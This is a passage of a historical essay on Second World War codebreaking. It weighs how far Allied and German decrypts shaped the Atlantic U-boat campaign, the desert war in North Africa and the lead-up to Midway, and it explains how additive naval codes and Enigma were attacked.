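From February to December 1942, the Allies fought the campaign without being able to read the U-boats' messages. This looks like an experiment in doing without the decrypts, and it seems clear that they had reduced sinkings. Oehlen found that U-boats sank merchant ships at two to three times the previous rate. Keegan gives 129 ships sunk in June 1942, 136 in July and 117 in August.

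Two other changes could account for much of the increase. The United States had entered the war in December 1941, and in January, before the blackout began, U-boats started attacking merchant ships that were sailing alone and almost unprotected along its east coast. The US Navy lacked the escorts to form coastal convoys, according to *Ultra and the Campaign Against the U-boats in World War II* (Russell, 1980). Decrypts would have been of limited help, because ships that had to follow the coast couldn't take wide detours. The U-boat fleet was also growing. About 35 U-boats were operating on the main convoy routes by the end of the year and 70 by March 1943, according to *Effects on U-boat Performance of Intelligence from Decryption of Allied Communication* (Behrens, 1954), a US Navy study based on Dönitz's war diary.

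The autumn of 1942 is better evidence than the spring, because by then the U-boats had returned to the convoy routes, where routeing mattered. Hinsley reports that losses there rose hugely, then fell markedly once Bletchley could read Shark again, even though the number of U-boats kept rising. Erskine estimates that the renewed decrypts probably helped to save 500,000 to 750,000 tons in December and January alone. That estimate is hard to reconcile with Russell's finding, from US Navy records, that for most of December the decrypts came after the operations they described.

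Oehlen tried to isolate the effect by comparing German submarines with Italian and Japanese ones, for which the Allies' access to messages did not change that December. In the four months after the break, German submarines sank about 0.8 fewer merchant ships a day relative to the others, a drop of roughly 32 per cent. But Italian and Japanese submarines sank few ships in those months, and mostly in other waters, so they are a poor guide to what would have happened in the North Atlantic in winter without the break. Keegan says that German codebreakers lost access to the convoy cipher on 15 December, one day after Oehlen's starting date, which would mean that some of the drop was not due to Bletchley's work. Other accounts date the German successes differently.

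### Following individual U-boats

Oehlen's main study avoids these broad comparisons by following individual U-boats from day to day. It is a job market paper, which economists circulate when applying for a first academic post, usually before a journal has reviewed it. It is still the most detailed attempt so far to measure the decrypts' effect.

He collected scans of all 43,272 decrypted U-boat messages in the British archives from December 1942 to the end of the war. Software searched each scan for the name of a U-boat or its commander and recorded whether the message gave a position. In a sample of 100 messages that he also read himself, the software found 42 of the 47 position reports, with no false positives. It made six mistakes in identifying U-boats, four of them because it mistook the word "will" for the name of a commander, Josef Will. He then matched the messages to the patrols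 and sinkings of 676 U-boats.

#### Odd and even days

His first test uses the German habit of changing the wheel order only on odd dates. Keys for even dates were easier to find, so if decrypts saved ships, U-boats should have sunk fewer on even days. The results were:

| | Daily average | Difference on even days |
|---|---|---|
| Hours to find the key | 30.3 | −8.3 |
| Merchant ships sunk, cipher readable | 0.75 | −0.17 (23%) |
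| Merchant ships sunk, cipher unreadable | 1.82 | −0.11 (6%) |
| U-boats sunk, cipher readable | 0.45 | +0.04 |

The third row is a check, because the date should not have mattered when the Allies could not read the cipher. Oehlen found no statistically significant difference in that case. But the gap between the two differences, 0.17 and 0.11 ships a day, is smaller than the standard error of either, so the check does not rule out chance. With an average delay of 30 hours, the Allies also often recovered an even day's key on the following odd day, so it isn't obvious why the benefit should appear on the even day. Oehlen treats this test only as suggestive.

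#### Before and after a position report

The more important test is an event study. For each day, Oehlen compared the U-boats whose position appeared in a decrypted message with others on patrol whose position had not appeared that day or in the previous five days. He followed both groups from five days before the message to five days after it.

Before U-boats gave away their position in a radio message, their success rate moved in much the same way as that of a comparison group. Afterwards, they sank 0.72 fewer merchant ships per 100 days on patrol than the comparison group. The average was 0.89, so they lost about 80 per cent of their effectiveness. Messages that gave no position had no such effect, which suggests that the contents mattered and not just the radio signal, whose source the Allies could roughly locate by taking bearings.

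This result shows the effect of decryption only if both groups would have continued to move in parallel had the Allies not read the message. The similar trends beforehand support this assumption but can't prove it. A U-boat might report its position because it had used up its torpedoes or was going home, and it would then sink fewer ships whether or not the Allies read the report. Oehlen partly addresses this problem by dropping messages that mention a convoy, and gets nearly the same result. A more direct test would compare reports that the Allies decrypted promptly with reports they decrypted too late to use, but his event study does not make this comparison.

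The size of the effect is also less certain than the headline figure suggests. U-boats that reported positions tended to be farther west than the others. When Oehlen reweights the comparison group to make it more similar, the drop is between 0.55 and 0.68 ships, or 50 to 65 per cent of the averages in those samples. A convoy that avoids one U-boat may also run into another, which would widen the gap between the two groups without saving any ships. Oehlen finds similar results after excluding comparison U-boats within 500 kilometres, but a diverted convoy could meet another U-boat farther away than that.

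#### From one U-boat to the whole campaign

Oehlen estimates the total number of ships saved in two parts. The first is a multiplication:

7,443 position reports × 6 days × 0.0072 ships a day ≈ 322 ships.

The second part covers ships that survived because decrypts had helped the Allies sink U-boats earlier. Oehlen simulated the U-boat fleet without those losses and found that it would have spent about 5,200 more days on patrol, enough to sink another 99 ships. Adding the two parts, he estimates that the decrypts saved 421 ships and some 6,700 lives. U-boats sank 601 ships in this period, so on his estimate the decrypts reduced shipping losses by about 40 per cent.

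The multiplication probably counts some days twice, because it assigns six days of reduced success to every report, even if the same U-boat reported again two days later. The total comes to about 44,700 days, well over half of all the days that U-boats spent on patrol. Oehlen names other omissions. For example, his model leaves out the special U-boats that refuelled others at sea, which makes the estimate too low, and it does not allow for the Allies having fewer ships left to lose, which makes it too high.

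Even if the figure of 421 is right, it does not settle whether the decrypts decided the campaign. Adding those ships to the actual losses gives an average of about 35 a month, compared with well over 100 in the summer of 1942. The Allies could probably have borne that, since their shipyards were building so many ships by then that they cancelled hundreds of orders before the war ended. However, an average over two and a half years can hide a few months of crisis. The data start in December 1942, so the study can't resolve the argument about 1941 or measure the blackout directly.

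### Using the source without losing it

The decrypts helped the Allies avoid U-boats much more than they helped sink them. Five days after a decrypted position report, a U-boat was 1.1 percentage points less likely to be afloat than one in the comparison group. That is about one extra U-boat sunk for every 90 reports.

U-boats were hard to catch even when the Allies had read their reported positions. On 9 June 1944 U-860 reported its exact position in the South Atlantic, and the Allies read the message the next day. An American escort carrier, a small aircraft carrier, was already searching the area for it, but its aircraft did not sight the U-boat until 15 June. They sank it after several attacks.

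Oehlen argues that the Allies also deliberately limited their use of decrypts. If U-boats had kept meeting aircraft in empty parts of the ocean, Dönitz might have concluded that the enemy was reading his messages and changed the cipher. Russell notes that the British used decrypts to destroy a fleet of German supply ships in June 1941, so successfully that the German naval staff held an inquiry, which blamed spies and chance. The Admiralty prohibited operations that would put the source at risk. It often delayed attacks until air reconnaissance or radio bearings could explain them, and it spread a rumour about a new long-range radar.

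He sets out the dilemma in a simple game with two periods. The Allies may or may not be reading the cipher, and the Germans do not know which. The Allies choose how much to achieve, *s*, which could stand for ships saved or U-boats sunk. Their gain is

*s* − *s*² ÷ 2θ,

where θ is their capacity, which is high (θ_H) if they read the cipher and low (θ_L) if they do not. With no future to worry about, they would do best by choosing *s* = θ. But the Germans see the result of that choice plus some random luck, which ranges over a total width φ. They pay for a better cipher if the result is too good for an enemy who can't read their messages, however lucky. In that case the Allies have only the low capacity in the second period. If β is the weight the Allies put on that period, the best first choice for an Allied side that reads the cipher is

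*s* = θ_H × [1 − β(θ_H − θ_L) ÷ 2φ].

If θ_H is 10, θ_L is 4, φ is 12 and β is 1, the Allies should choose 7.5 instead of 10, which raises the chance that the Germans keep the old cipher from 50 to about 71 per cent. If luck plays a bigger part and φ is 24, the Allies can choose 8.75. Oehlen uses this effect of luck to explain the difference between saving ships and sinking U-boats. Dönitz knew exactly how many U-boats he had lost, but he had only a rough idea of how many merchant ships he ought to have found. The Allies could therefore divert convoys freely but had to be more careful about attacking U-boats.

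The model also predicts less restraint as the end of the war approaches and the future matters less. As predicted, position reports led to more U-boat losses in 1944–45 than in 1942–43. The reports also had a larger effect in American waters than in British ones. This fits the recollection of Kenneth Knowles, who tracked U-boats for the US Navy, that his British counterpart was far more cautious with Ultra. Nearly all the extra losses were U-boats with the more successful commanders, so the Allies may have saved their riskier attacks for the most dangerous targets.

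Many of these patterns would also appear if the Allies had too few aircraft and ships to chase every report. They would go after the best commanders first and sink more U-boats as their forces grew. Oehlen acknowledges this, but points out that the British had more aircraft bases within reach and still made less use of the reports, which is harder to explain by a lack of forces. Good documentary evidence shows that the Allies held back, but nobody knows how many U-boats escaped because of it.

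### March to May 1943

By early 1943 Dönitz had about 120 U-boats at sea in the Atlantic, and it became extremely difficult to route convoys around them all. In late February about 20 U-boats attacked convoy ON 166 over several days. The Allies were reading their messages with only a day's delay, but Russell thinks even instant decrypts would have made little difference by then, because the convoy could no longer get away. Hinsley likewise says the size of the U-boat fleet made evasive routeing impossible in March.

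Two months later the U-boats had lost. Behrens gives these figures for the North Atlantic:

| Month (1943) | Ships sunk by U-boats | U-boats sunk | Ships sunk per U-boat lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 36 | 10 | 3.6 |
| March | 48 | 6 | 8.0 |
| April | 20 | 10 | 2.0 |
| May | 19 | 34 | 0.56 |

Dönitz could not afford to lose nearly two U-boats for every merchant ship, and in May he withdrew from the North Atlantic convoy routes.

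Apart from the nine days in March, the Allies were reading Shark for most of this period, so better codebreaking can't be the main reason for the change. The forces available to protect convoys had changed much more. Long-range aircraft closed the "air gap", the stretch of mid-ocean that land-based planes had not been able to reach. Improved radar found U-boats on the surface, and direction-finding sets on the escorts picked up radio signals from any nearby. Support groups, some with aircraft carriers, could stay to hunt a U-boat while the convoy sailed on with its regular escort. Of the 60 U-boats the Allies sank in those four months, land-based aircraft sank 30, surface ships 27 and carrier aircraft three.

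These figures record which weapon sank a U-boat, not how the Allies found it. Decrypts could show which convoys were in danger and where to send aircraft and support groups. Hinsley therefore calls Ultra's influence on the offensive enormous, though he lists it as one factor among several and says the offensive would have been impossible without the new equipment and forces. Oehlen's results suggest a smaller role. One extra sinking per 90 reports comes to about 80 U-boats between December 1942 and the end of the war, or roughly one in six of those lost.

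Allan Millett and Williamson Murray, whom HistoryNet quotes, go further than Hinsley and call the antisubmarine battle of 1943 the only episode of the war in which intelligence alone had a decisive effect on operations. The word "alone" is hard to defend, because the Allies had the same intelligence in March, the U-boats' best month that year. Keegan, by contrast, thinks the Allies could have won the battle without codebreakers. He cites the historian Clay Blair's count that U-boats sank only 272 of the 43,526 ships that sailed in convoy during the war. But that number already includes the benefit of evasive routeing, so it can't show that the Allies didn't need it. Oehlen puts the risk per convoy voyage at 0.62 per cent when the Allies could read the cipher and 0.95 per cent when they could not, though the confounders of 1942 affect this comparison too.

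The rest of 1943 supports Keegan on the main point. From June to August the Allies sank about 80 U-boats worldwide, although some of the July and August keys took weeks to break. Decrypts did help American carrier groups find the U-boats that refuelled others, which had let those others stay at sea much longer. In the autumn the U-boats returned to the convoy routes with a new torpedo that homed in on the sound of a ship, but in October they lost seven boats for every merchant ship they sank.

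Without the decrypts, the Allies would have lost many more ships in the winter of 1942–43, and perhaps some of the escorts and tankers they needed for the spring. Erskine estimates that without the codebooks from U-559, the Allies would not have controlled the Atlantic until the second half of 1943 at the earliest, but he believes they would still have defeated the U-boats. If he is right, codebreaking shortened the campaign and reduced the number of sailors who died in it, but did not decide who won.

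## German codebreaking and the contest over ciphers, 1940–1945

While Bletchley was reading the orders to U-boats, the German navy was often reading the messages that steered convoys around them. Its codebreaking service was the B-Dienst, short for *Beobachtungsdienst* ("observation service"), and Wilhelm Tranow ran the section that attacked British ciphers. According to an official history released by the NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, the section's success against the main British systems peaked in 1940, fell in 1941, peaked again in 1942 and fell to almost nothing in June 1943. German and Italian codebreakers had other successes, including against the American attaché's cipher in Cairo, but the effect of breaking the convoy cipher is the easiest to measure.

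### A codebook and a table of numbers

British warships mostly used books rather than machines for their secret messages. A clerk looked up each word or phrase in a codebook and wrote down its four-digit group. He then disguised each group by adding or subtracting a second group, taken from a table of 15,000, digit by digit without carrying. An indicator in the message showed the receiver where in the table to start.

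Suppose the group for "convoy" is 4172 and the next number in the table is 3856. Adding them without carrying gives 7928. If another clerk uses the same table number to disguise 2905, he gets 5751. An eavesdropper who subtracts 5751 from 7928 without borrowing gets 2277, which is also the difference between 4172 and 2905, because the table number cancels out. With enough overlapping messages, he can look for the differences that common code groups produce. Each pair he identifies gives him a table number to use on every other message that overlaps there, so the system became less secure as the table was used more heavily.

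The way the British used their naval codes helped the Germans begin breaking them. The Admiralty's *Review of the Security of Naval Codes and Cyphers* (1945), which drew on captured records and interrogations, explains that from 1934 the navy sent routine messages in one codebook without a cipher table. The B-Dienst had largely reconstructed that book by 1935. When the navy began using the same book with a table in 1938, the Germans could use their knowledge of the book to learn how to strip the table off. They then moved on to the more secret Naval Cypher. By the spring of 1940 they were reading 30 to 50 per cent of the messages they intercepted in it, including nearly everything important about the Norwegian campaign.

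In January 1941 the British began to disguise the indicators, so the Germans could no longer see which messages overlapped. For four weeks the B-Dienst read nothing, and afterwards it read barely a tenth of what it had before. Its staff knew how to attack the new procedure but needed two or three times as many trained people, and they had no punched-card machines. In September the British replaced the disguise with another procedure, which turned out to be weaker, and the B-Dienst could read more messages again.

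Naval Cypher No. 3, which the British and Americans shared for Atlantic convoys, took effect in June 1941. The Germans could pick out its messages by their distinctive call signs, and until April 1942 nearly all of them used a single table. By mid-February 1942 the B-Dienst had made great progress with the new codebook, and at times that year it read as much as 80 per cent of the messages it intercepted.

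The B-Dienst made this breakthrough by hand. The Admiralty found that the B-Dienst first used Hollerith punched-card machines three months later, around mid-May 1942. The machines helped considerably from then on because they could pick out repeated groups much faster than clerks could. But Keegan is right that the B-Dienst relied mainly on people. When a cipher's table was overused, patient clerks could break it without a machine like the bombe, which was needed against Enigma.

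One British precaution inadvertently helped the Germans. From August 1942 clerks took the numbers for addresses from the left-hand pages of the table and those for the text from the right-hand pages, to protect the text from guesses based on standard addresses. This nearly halved the space available for the text, and overlaps reached their highest level yet. The British brought back the disguised indicators on 15 December, which set the Germans back again, but by February 1943 the Germans sometimes knew of a convoy's movements 10 to 20 hours in advance. Nearly every day until June, they also read the Admiralty's daily estimate of U-boat positions, which they could use to predict the routes convoys would take to avoid the U-boats.

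### What the convoy cipher cost the Allies

Behrens tried to measure the effect of German codebreaking using Dönitz's captured war diary. He examined every convoy between North America and Britain from July 1942 to March 1944, leaving out the summer of 1943, when the U-boats had withdrawn from the route. He called a convoy "compromised" if the diary showed that Dönitz had used decrypted messages to plan an operation against it.

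| Period | Convoys | Compromised | Contacted by U-boats | Ships sunk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 1942 | 100 | 3 | 37 | 123 |
| January–May 1943 | 79 | 21 | 38 | 126 |
| September 1943–March 1944 | 87 | 15 | 16 | 14 |
| Total | 266 | 39 | 91 | 263 |

U-boats found 23 of the 39 compromised convoys (59 per cent) and 68 of the other 227 (30 per cent). To allow for the changing number of U-boats, Behrens converted these contacts into a search rate, the area that one U-boat would have to search in a day to find that many convoys if they were scattered at random. The rate was 3,950 square miles a day for compromised convoys and 1,900 for the rest. The difference shows that the decrypts roughly doubled the chance of contact, though the higher figure isn't an area that anyone searched, since the purpose of the decrypts was to avoid searching at random.

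He then estimated what would have happened without them. The U-boats spent 18,666 days on patrol in an area of about 3 million square miles, with an average of 6.6 convoys at sea. At the lower search rate, the expected number of contacts is

1,900 × 18,666 × 6.6 ÷ 3,000,000 ≈ 78,

compared with the actual 91. Each contact with a convoy that was not compromised cost the Allies an average of 174 ÷ 68 ≈ 2.56 ships, so 78 contacts would have cost about 199. The U-boats actually sank 263, or 64 more. About half of the difference comes from the 13 extra contacts. The other half arises because the Allies lost more ships per contact, 3.9 on average, when a convoy was compromised. Dönitz could place more U-boats near a convoy he expected.

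Pooling the three periods does not seem to have distorted the result, even though conditions changed greatly between them. If the compromised convoys had lost ships at the same rate as the other convoys in each period, they would have lost about 63 fewer ships. Nearly all of these extra losses came before June 1943.

It is harder to decide which convoys were compromised. Behrens counts only three for the second half of 1942, when the Admiralty says the Germans were at times reading most of the convoy cipher. Many of those decrypts probably came too late or contained nothing about routes. But Dönitz had also learned the convoys' timetable and usual routes from earlier decrypts, and he could use that knowledge even when his staff recorded no particular message. In January 1943 he noted with surprise in his diary that the English had kept to almost the same routes for six months. If intelligence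 helped him find convoys that Behrens treats as unaffected, the estimate of 64 is too low. Behrens thinks 100 is quite possible.

Another bias works in the opposite direction. Dönitz chose which convoys to attack in strength, and U-boats sent after one convoy could not look for another. In early May 1943, for example, about 40 U-boats, nearly the whole force in the North Atlantic, chased convoy ONS 5. Without decrypts, Dönitz would have found some of the convoys that he let pass. The effect on a single convoy therefore overstates the effect on the campaign, so "more than 60 ships" is a reasonable estimate but not a firm minimum.

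Sinkings collapsed after German access ended, but Behrens warns against attributing the collapse to the lost decrypts. Between the second half of 1942 and the winter of 1943–44, the rate at which U-boats found convoys fell to about two-thirds of its earlier level, while the rate at which they sank ships fell to about a sixth (both after allowing for the number of U-boats and convoys). If the lost decrypts had only made convoys harder to find, sinkings would have fallen by about a third. Most of the additional fall occurred because escorts and aircraft kept U-boats from attacking after they had made contact. Air patrols also contributed to the decline in contacts by forcing U-boats to stay submerged, where they could see very little.

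OP-20-G's *German Naval Communication Intelligence*, an account by the US Navy's codebreaking organisation, lists at least 39 confirmed or presumed cases in which the Germans used decrypted Allied messages between January and June 1943. (These are individual cases, not Behrens's 39 convoys.) The highest monthly total was 15 in May, when Dönitz gave up the convoy routes. This timing is further evidence that German codebreaking, though it helped sink ships, could not save the campaign, much as Allied codebreaking could not stop the heavy losses in March.

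### Proving the leak and closing it

The Allies learned for certain that the Germans were reading convoy messages when they read the U-boats' own messages. In February 1943, American analysts noticed that U-boats had repositioned suspiciously well to meet convoy ON 166. In March the Allies ordered convoy HX 229 to turn due east, and about a day later a group of U-boats was ordered to a new area at high speed. The Germans seem to have recovered only part of the Allied order, because they kept forming their lines too far north. A U-boat on its way to refuel found the convoy by chance.

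Proof that the Germans were reading Naval Cypher No. 3 came in May, when U-boats found convoy HX 237 despite a detour that should have kept it clear of them. The analysts broke three specially enciphered German messages, using variations on the German for "an expected convoy" as a crib. One gave the convoy's position at a particular time on 6 May. An Allied escort had reported its position for the same time in Naval Cypher No. 3, and the two positions were less than two nautical miles apart. The analysts needed several days to find the match because they did not normally see Allied convoy messages, and so had spent months studying what the Germans knew without being able to compare it with what the Allies had sent.

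On 10 June 1943 the Allies replaced Naval Cypher No. 3 with No. 5. The Germans still recovered some routes for stragglers, and OP-20-G confirmed one case in October and another in November, so the Admiralty's statement that they had no further success with Naval Cypher is slightly too strong. According to Behrens, these successes were of little use to the Germans. From the start of 1944, a new way of taking numbers from the tables made the shared cipher much safer still. About 250 Germans worked out the principle of the method from another British code, but they never read current messages that used it.

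Cipher machines offered a more lasting solution. The Americans already used them for nearly all their most secret naval messages. Their best machine, SIGABA, had five wheels to encipher the message and two more sets of five to control how those wheels moved. Between one and four of the enciphering wheels turned after each letter, in an irregular pattern. Enigma's wheels moved predictably, and the bombe depended on this. SIGABA also had no reflector, so a letter could be enciphered as itself.

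The British equivalent, Typex, was closer to Enigma, and in July 1942 it carried about a third of British naval traffic. But there were too few machines for most ships, so the convoy escorts had to use books. The US Navy designed an adaptor that let Typex and the American machine work together, and the resulting Combined Cipher Machine entered use in the North Atlantic on 1 November 1943. It arrived too late to affect the outcome in the Atlantic, but it removed the need to keep overloading the tables. *The Combined Cipher machine* (2025) notes that historians have paid little attention to it.

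The US Navy's *Compromise of Allied Codes and Ciphers by German Naval Communication Intelligence* records that the Germans failed against both US Navy ciphers and Typex. Bletchley's experience of attacking Enigma probably helped protect Typex. Its staff reviewed Typex in 1943 and found it particularly vulnerable to stereotyped openings, which they used as cribs against Enigma. From that December, operators moved the opening words to the middle of the message.

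Securing one's own ciphers and breaking the enemy's can both give a side an information advantage, but the advantage from codebreaking is easier to lose. Bletchley could lose the ability to read Shark overnight if the Germans changed a procedure, and it had to hide its success, whereas the Allies lost nothing if the Germans realised that they could not read SIGABA. Securing ciphers was difficult because it meant supplying new books or machines to hundreds of ships and shore stations and getting them all to change at once. Its value is also easy to overlook, because it lies in messages that the enemy did not read.

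### Why the Germans kept trusting Enigma

Dönitz repeatedly suspected that the Allies were reading his messages. Weapons and Warfare, a military history website, describes how Allied destroyers surprised U-459 while it was refuelling an Italian submarine far from the usual convoy lanes. Then, on 18 April 1943, the B-Dienst intercepted an Allied report that placed twenty U-boats in a rectangle of the North Atlantic where there were in fact eighteen. Dönitz again asked Vice-Admiral Erhard Maertens to investigate Enigma's security, and Maertens again concluded that it was secure.

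His conclusion was wrong but plausible. The rectangle measured roughly 360 by 265 nautical miles, and the Allies might have estimated it from bearings on the U-boats' radio signals. Other incidents could also be explained without a broken cipher. In June 1943 American carrier aircraft sank the supply submarine U-118 within six miles of a meeting place that the Germans had announced by radio, but the carrier was protecting a convoy that had recently passed through the area. In August, U-boat headquarters blamed unexplained losses on carriers and warned that all carrier aircraft probably had radar. Since the Allies did have more carriers and better radar, each loss was only weak evidence that the cipher had been broken.

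The investigators also misjudged what an attack on Enigma required. They assumed that captured keys would help the enemy only until the keys expired, but a captured codebook could supply cribs for months. Some German cryptanalysts understood that cribs could break Enigma in principle, but they thought the work would be prohibitive, as it would have been for clerks working by hand. Because they judged the machine's security by the effort they could imagine making themselves, the Allied lead in machinery made the Germans less likely to suspect that lead. The investigators were not independent either, since the naval communications service was responsible for Germany's own ciphers as well as for the B-Dienst.

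The inquiries had some effect. The Germans kept tightening their procedures, and the fourth wheel kept the Allies from reading U-boat messages for ten months. But the Germans never replaced Enigma, so after each setback Bletchley could build on what it already knew. Its advantage over the U-boats lasted, with interruptions, from 1941 to the end of the war.

Germany could read Naval Cypher No. 3 for only about sixteen months, from February 1942 to June 1943. It lost this access partly because the Allies could look for their own secrets in the German messages they decrypted. The B-Dienst could not check Enigma in the same way, because the Allies sent Ultra in ciphers that it could not read. German staff were also careless with the navy's rules, which required them to paraphrase urgent information from decrypts and never to mention its source. OP-20-G thought that if they had followed those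 rules more carefully, the Americans might never have been able to prove the leak.

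## North Africa and Midway, 1941–1942

People most often cite the desert war in North Africa and the Battle of Midway as cases where codebreaking turned a battle. In North Africa, as in the Atlantic, each side read some of the other's messages, and the advantage shifted between them several times in a year. At Midway, the US Navy learned enough about a single Japanese plan to ambush the fleet carrying it out.

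In North Africa, a British army defending Egypt and the Suez Canal fought an Italian and German army based in Libya. Nearly everything Rommel, the German commander, needed had to come by ship from Italy. British aircraft, submarines and warships could attack those ships from Malta, an island near the route.

### Sinking Rommel's supplies

At the end of June 1941 Bletchley broke an Italian machine cipher used for messages about shipping. It decrypted 600 of these messages in July 1941 and 4,000 in July 1942. From mid-September to the end of November 1941 it also read the German army's Enigma keys in Africa, so the British could follow the condition and movements of Rommel's units as well as his supplies.

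Hinsley thinks that the sinkings kept Rommel from advancing again before the British attacked him in November, in an offensive called Crusader. Together with the army decrypts, they helped the British turn the battle and drive him back to El Agheila, in western Libya, by the end of the year. Without Ultra, Hinsley believes, Rommel would probably have reached Egypt that winter. He gives these figures for Axis losses on the route to Africa:

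| Period | Share sunk |
|---|---|
| Before Crusader | 20% of ships |
| During Crusader | 50% of ships |
| Second half of August 1942 | 33% of cargo, including 41% of fuel |
| October 1942 | 45% of cargo |

These are total losses, including ships the British might have found by searching the sea without Ultra. Hinsley does not estimate how many ships that would have been, so the figures cannot show how much difference the decrypts made.

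The decrypts were of little use the following winter without forces to act on them. Germany had sent more aircraft and U-boats to the Mediterranean because of its shipping losses, and by the end of 1941 these had neutralised Malta. Bletchley was still reading the Italian cipher, but Hinsley says the loss of Malta's striking power cancelled out the value of the decrypts.

### Rommel's "good source"

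Bletchley lost the army's Enigma keys in early December 1941. A few weeks later, the Germans began reading the messages of Major Bonner Fellers, the American military attaché in Cairo, who reported to Washington on everything he could learn about the British. According to RealClearHistory's *Intelligence Isn't Always Decisive* (2024), the Italians had stolen his code in 1941, and the Hungarians reportedly gave the Germans a table for it that December. The Germans therefore relied more on theft than on calculation to read his messages.

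Rommel called Fellers's reports "the good source". HistoryNet says that the Germans had this source for six months and eleven days, and that it was faster than Ultra. Warfare History Network reports that they needed about two hours to identify, decode and translate one of Fellers's messages. Bletchley, by contrast, took at least a week to read the German army's Enigma until midway through the battle of Gazala, which began in late May 1942. Rommel also had a skilled radio intercept company under Captain Alfred Seebohm, which listened to British units in the field.

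Rommel resumed his offensive on 21 January 1942 and by 6 February had pushed the British back to Gazala, west of the port of Tobruk. In May he attacked again and heavily defeated them. Tobruk surrendered on 21 June with about 30,000 men, according to the International Churchill Society (2013).

These successes coincide closely with the months when the Germans could read Fellers's reports. In a wartime telegram released by the NSA, an American diplomat passed on a claim that Rommel advanced as far as he did partly because the Axis had deciphered a message from Cairo about the weakness of British equipment in Libya. But the claim came from an Italian intelligence officer through a friend in the Vatican, so it is weak evidence about what Rommel was thinking.

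Rommel had already advanced to the Egyptian frontier in the spring of 1941, before the Germans could read Fellers's code. At Gazala his anti-tank guns destroyed many British tanks, and those losses would have hurt the British badly even if he had not read Fellers's reports. The reports probably made Rommel's attacks more effective, but there is little evidence that he would have lost at Gazala without them.

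British intelligence before Gazala was better than the result suggests. Bletchley recovered one army key in mid-April and gave a month's notice that Rommel would attack in late May. But the decrypts contained nothing about how he planned to attack, which the British needed to know to place their forces.

### Did Ultra alone keep Rommel out of Egypt?

In June 1942 the British regained the advantage. From the first week of the month Bletchley read both army keys with an average delay of 24 hours, and it broke another key that the German army and air force used to coordinate their operations. From 11 July the British decrypted messages in that key in Cairo to save time. At the end of June the Germans lost access to Fellers's reports.

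The improvement came too late to save Tobruk, partly because British commanders needed time to learn to use so much information. They retreated to El Alamein, about 60 miles west of Alexandria, and stopped Rommel there in July. That battle ended on 27 July, according to New Lines Magazine's *The Espionage That Won and Almost Lost the War at El Alamein*, but two more followed before the British drove him out of Egypt in November. General Auchinleck, the British commander, said that without Ultra "Rommel would certainly have got through to Cairo". Hinsley agrees and says that Ultra alone prevented Rommel from exploiting his victory at Gazala.

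Those are different claims. Auchinleck's claim makes Ultra necessary, which leaves room for other things to have been necessary too. Hinsley's word "alone" does not, and several other things had also changed in Britain's favour:

- **Ground.** The front at El Alamein ran between the sea and the Qattara Depression, which tanks could not easily cross. Rommel could not drive around the southern end of the line as he had at Gazala.
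- **Supplies.** His army was exhausted and far from its main ports, while the British were close to their bases.
- **German intelligence.** Besides losing Fellers's reports, Rommel lost most of Seebohm's company on 10 July, when Australian troops overran it.

Hinsley points out that the Axis authorities expected to reach Cairo. According to decrypts from early July, Rommel's army had asked for maps of Egypt's main cities, Italian warships were preparing to escort troop convoys there, and Hitler wanted special efforts to reinforce Rommel. This is good evidence of what the Axis authorities expected, but they could have been wrong, as they repeatedly had been about the security of Enigma. Hinsley also says that an analysis of how the British used the decrypts in June and July supports Auchinleck, though he does not set out that analysis in his lecture.

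Auchinleck may well have been right. His army had just suffered a heavy defeat, and knowing where Rommel would strike let him use his remaining forces where they were needed, so Ultra could have been decisive for the campaign that July. But Ultra gave the same commanders much the same information in June without saving Tobruk, so it is hard to believe that Ultra alone stopped Rommel. Hinsley's case that Ultra shortened the war relies partly on the claim that Britain would have lost Egypt without it.

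Malta's survival also mattered. Rommel persuaded his superiors to let him press on into Egypt, and the planned attack on the island never happened. The International Churchill Society suggests that heavy losses among German airborne troops in Crete may have influenced that decision. If so, Ultra helped to save Malta, because Crete's defenders, though defeated, had used it to inflict those losses a year earlier.

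### Alam Halfa and El Alamein

From 17 August the British knew the approximate date and the exact plan of Rommel's next attack. He struck at Alam Halfa at the end of the month and gave up after two days. Hinsley attributes the result to the renewed attacks on shipping, which had sunk much of Rommel's fuel. He does not think the British beat Rommel in the field, even though they knew his plan.

On 23 October General Montgomery attacked at El Alamein with about five times as many tanks and aircraft as Rommel. Ultra helped by guiding attacks on shipping and showing how short of supplies and men Rommel was, but Hinsley thinks the difference in forces influenced the battle more. He says the same in *Ultra and Mediterranean Strategy 1941-1945*, his London Review of Books review of a book by Ralph Bennett, who had worked at Bletchley.

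In *The Lost Keys to El Alamein*, Flicke, a German cryptanalyst, blames Rommel's defeat on the loss of the Cairo source. That loss may have contributed to Rommel's failure in July, but it is a poor explanation for October, when knowing British strength in detail would not have given him more tanks or fuel. Montgomery had a constant supply of Ultra intelligence, yet his army failed to cut off Rommel's retreat.

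### How the Japanese naval code worked

In the Pacific, the United States was weaker than Japan but had better intelligence. Japan had damaged the American fleet at Pearl Harbor, Hawaii, in December 1941 and then conquered much of South-East Asia. Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto, who commanded Japan's Combined Fleet, planned to attack Midway, an atoll about 1,100 nautical miles north-west of Pearl Harbor, and destroy the remaining American warships when they came to defend it. Many of the messages arranging this operation used a code the Americans called JN-25.

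JN-25 worked like the British naval codes that the B-Dienst read. The sender encoded a message with a codebook, then added numbers from a table to the code groups without carrying. Weadon's *The Battle of Midway* describes a codebook of about 45,000 five-digit groups. Before Pearl Harbor, the Americans could read only 10 to 15 per cent of the code.

To remove the table numbers, they needed messages that used the same part of the table. Invention & Technology's *The Code War* gives the example of a table with 30,000 numbers and a typical message of 15 words. If senders choose their starting points at random, the chance that two such messages overlap by at least one number is

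29 ÷ 30,000 ≈ 1 in 1,030.

A thousand messages form about 500,000 pairs, of which roughly 480 would overlap. The codebreakers would need 20,000 messages for each table number to be used in ten of them on average. They therefore had to collect a great deal of traffic and search it for a few useful overlaps.

A Japanese precaution against transmission errors made the codebreakers' work easier. Every valid code group was divisible by three, so a receiver could detect many mistakes. For example, a sender who adds the table number 61905 to the code group 28437, without carrying, transmits 89332. A codebreaker who subtracts 61905 recovers 28437, whose digits add up to 24, a multiple of three. If he wrongly subtracts 61805, he gets 28537, whose digits add up to 25, so he can reject 61805.

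A wrong table number passes this test about one time in three. If it has to pass on ten overlapping messages, the chance falls to about

(1 ÷ 3)¹⁰ ≈ 1 in 59,000.

Only 33,334 five-digit numbers are divisible by three, so Weadon's figure of 45,000 groups seems too high for a book that followed this rule. The US Navy later built a machine called Mamba that used the same property (*The Story of Mamba*, 2015).

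### What the punched-card machines did

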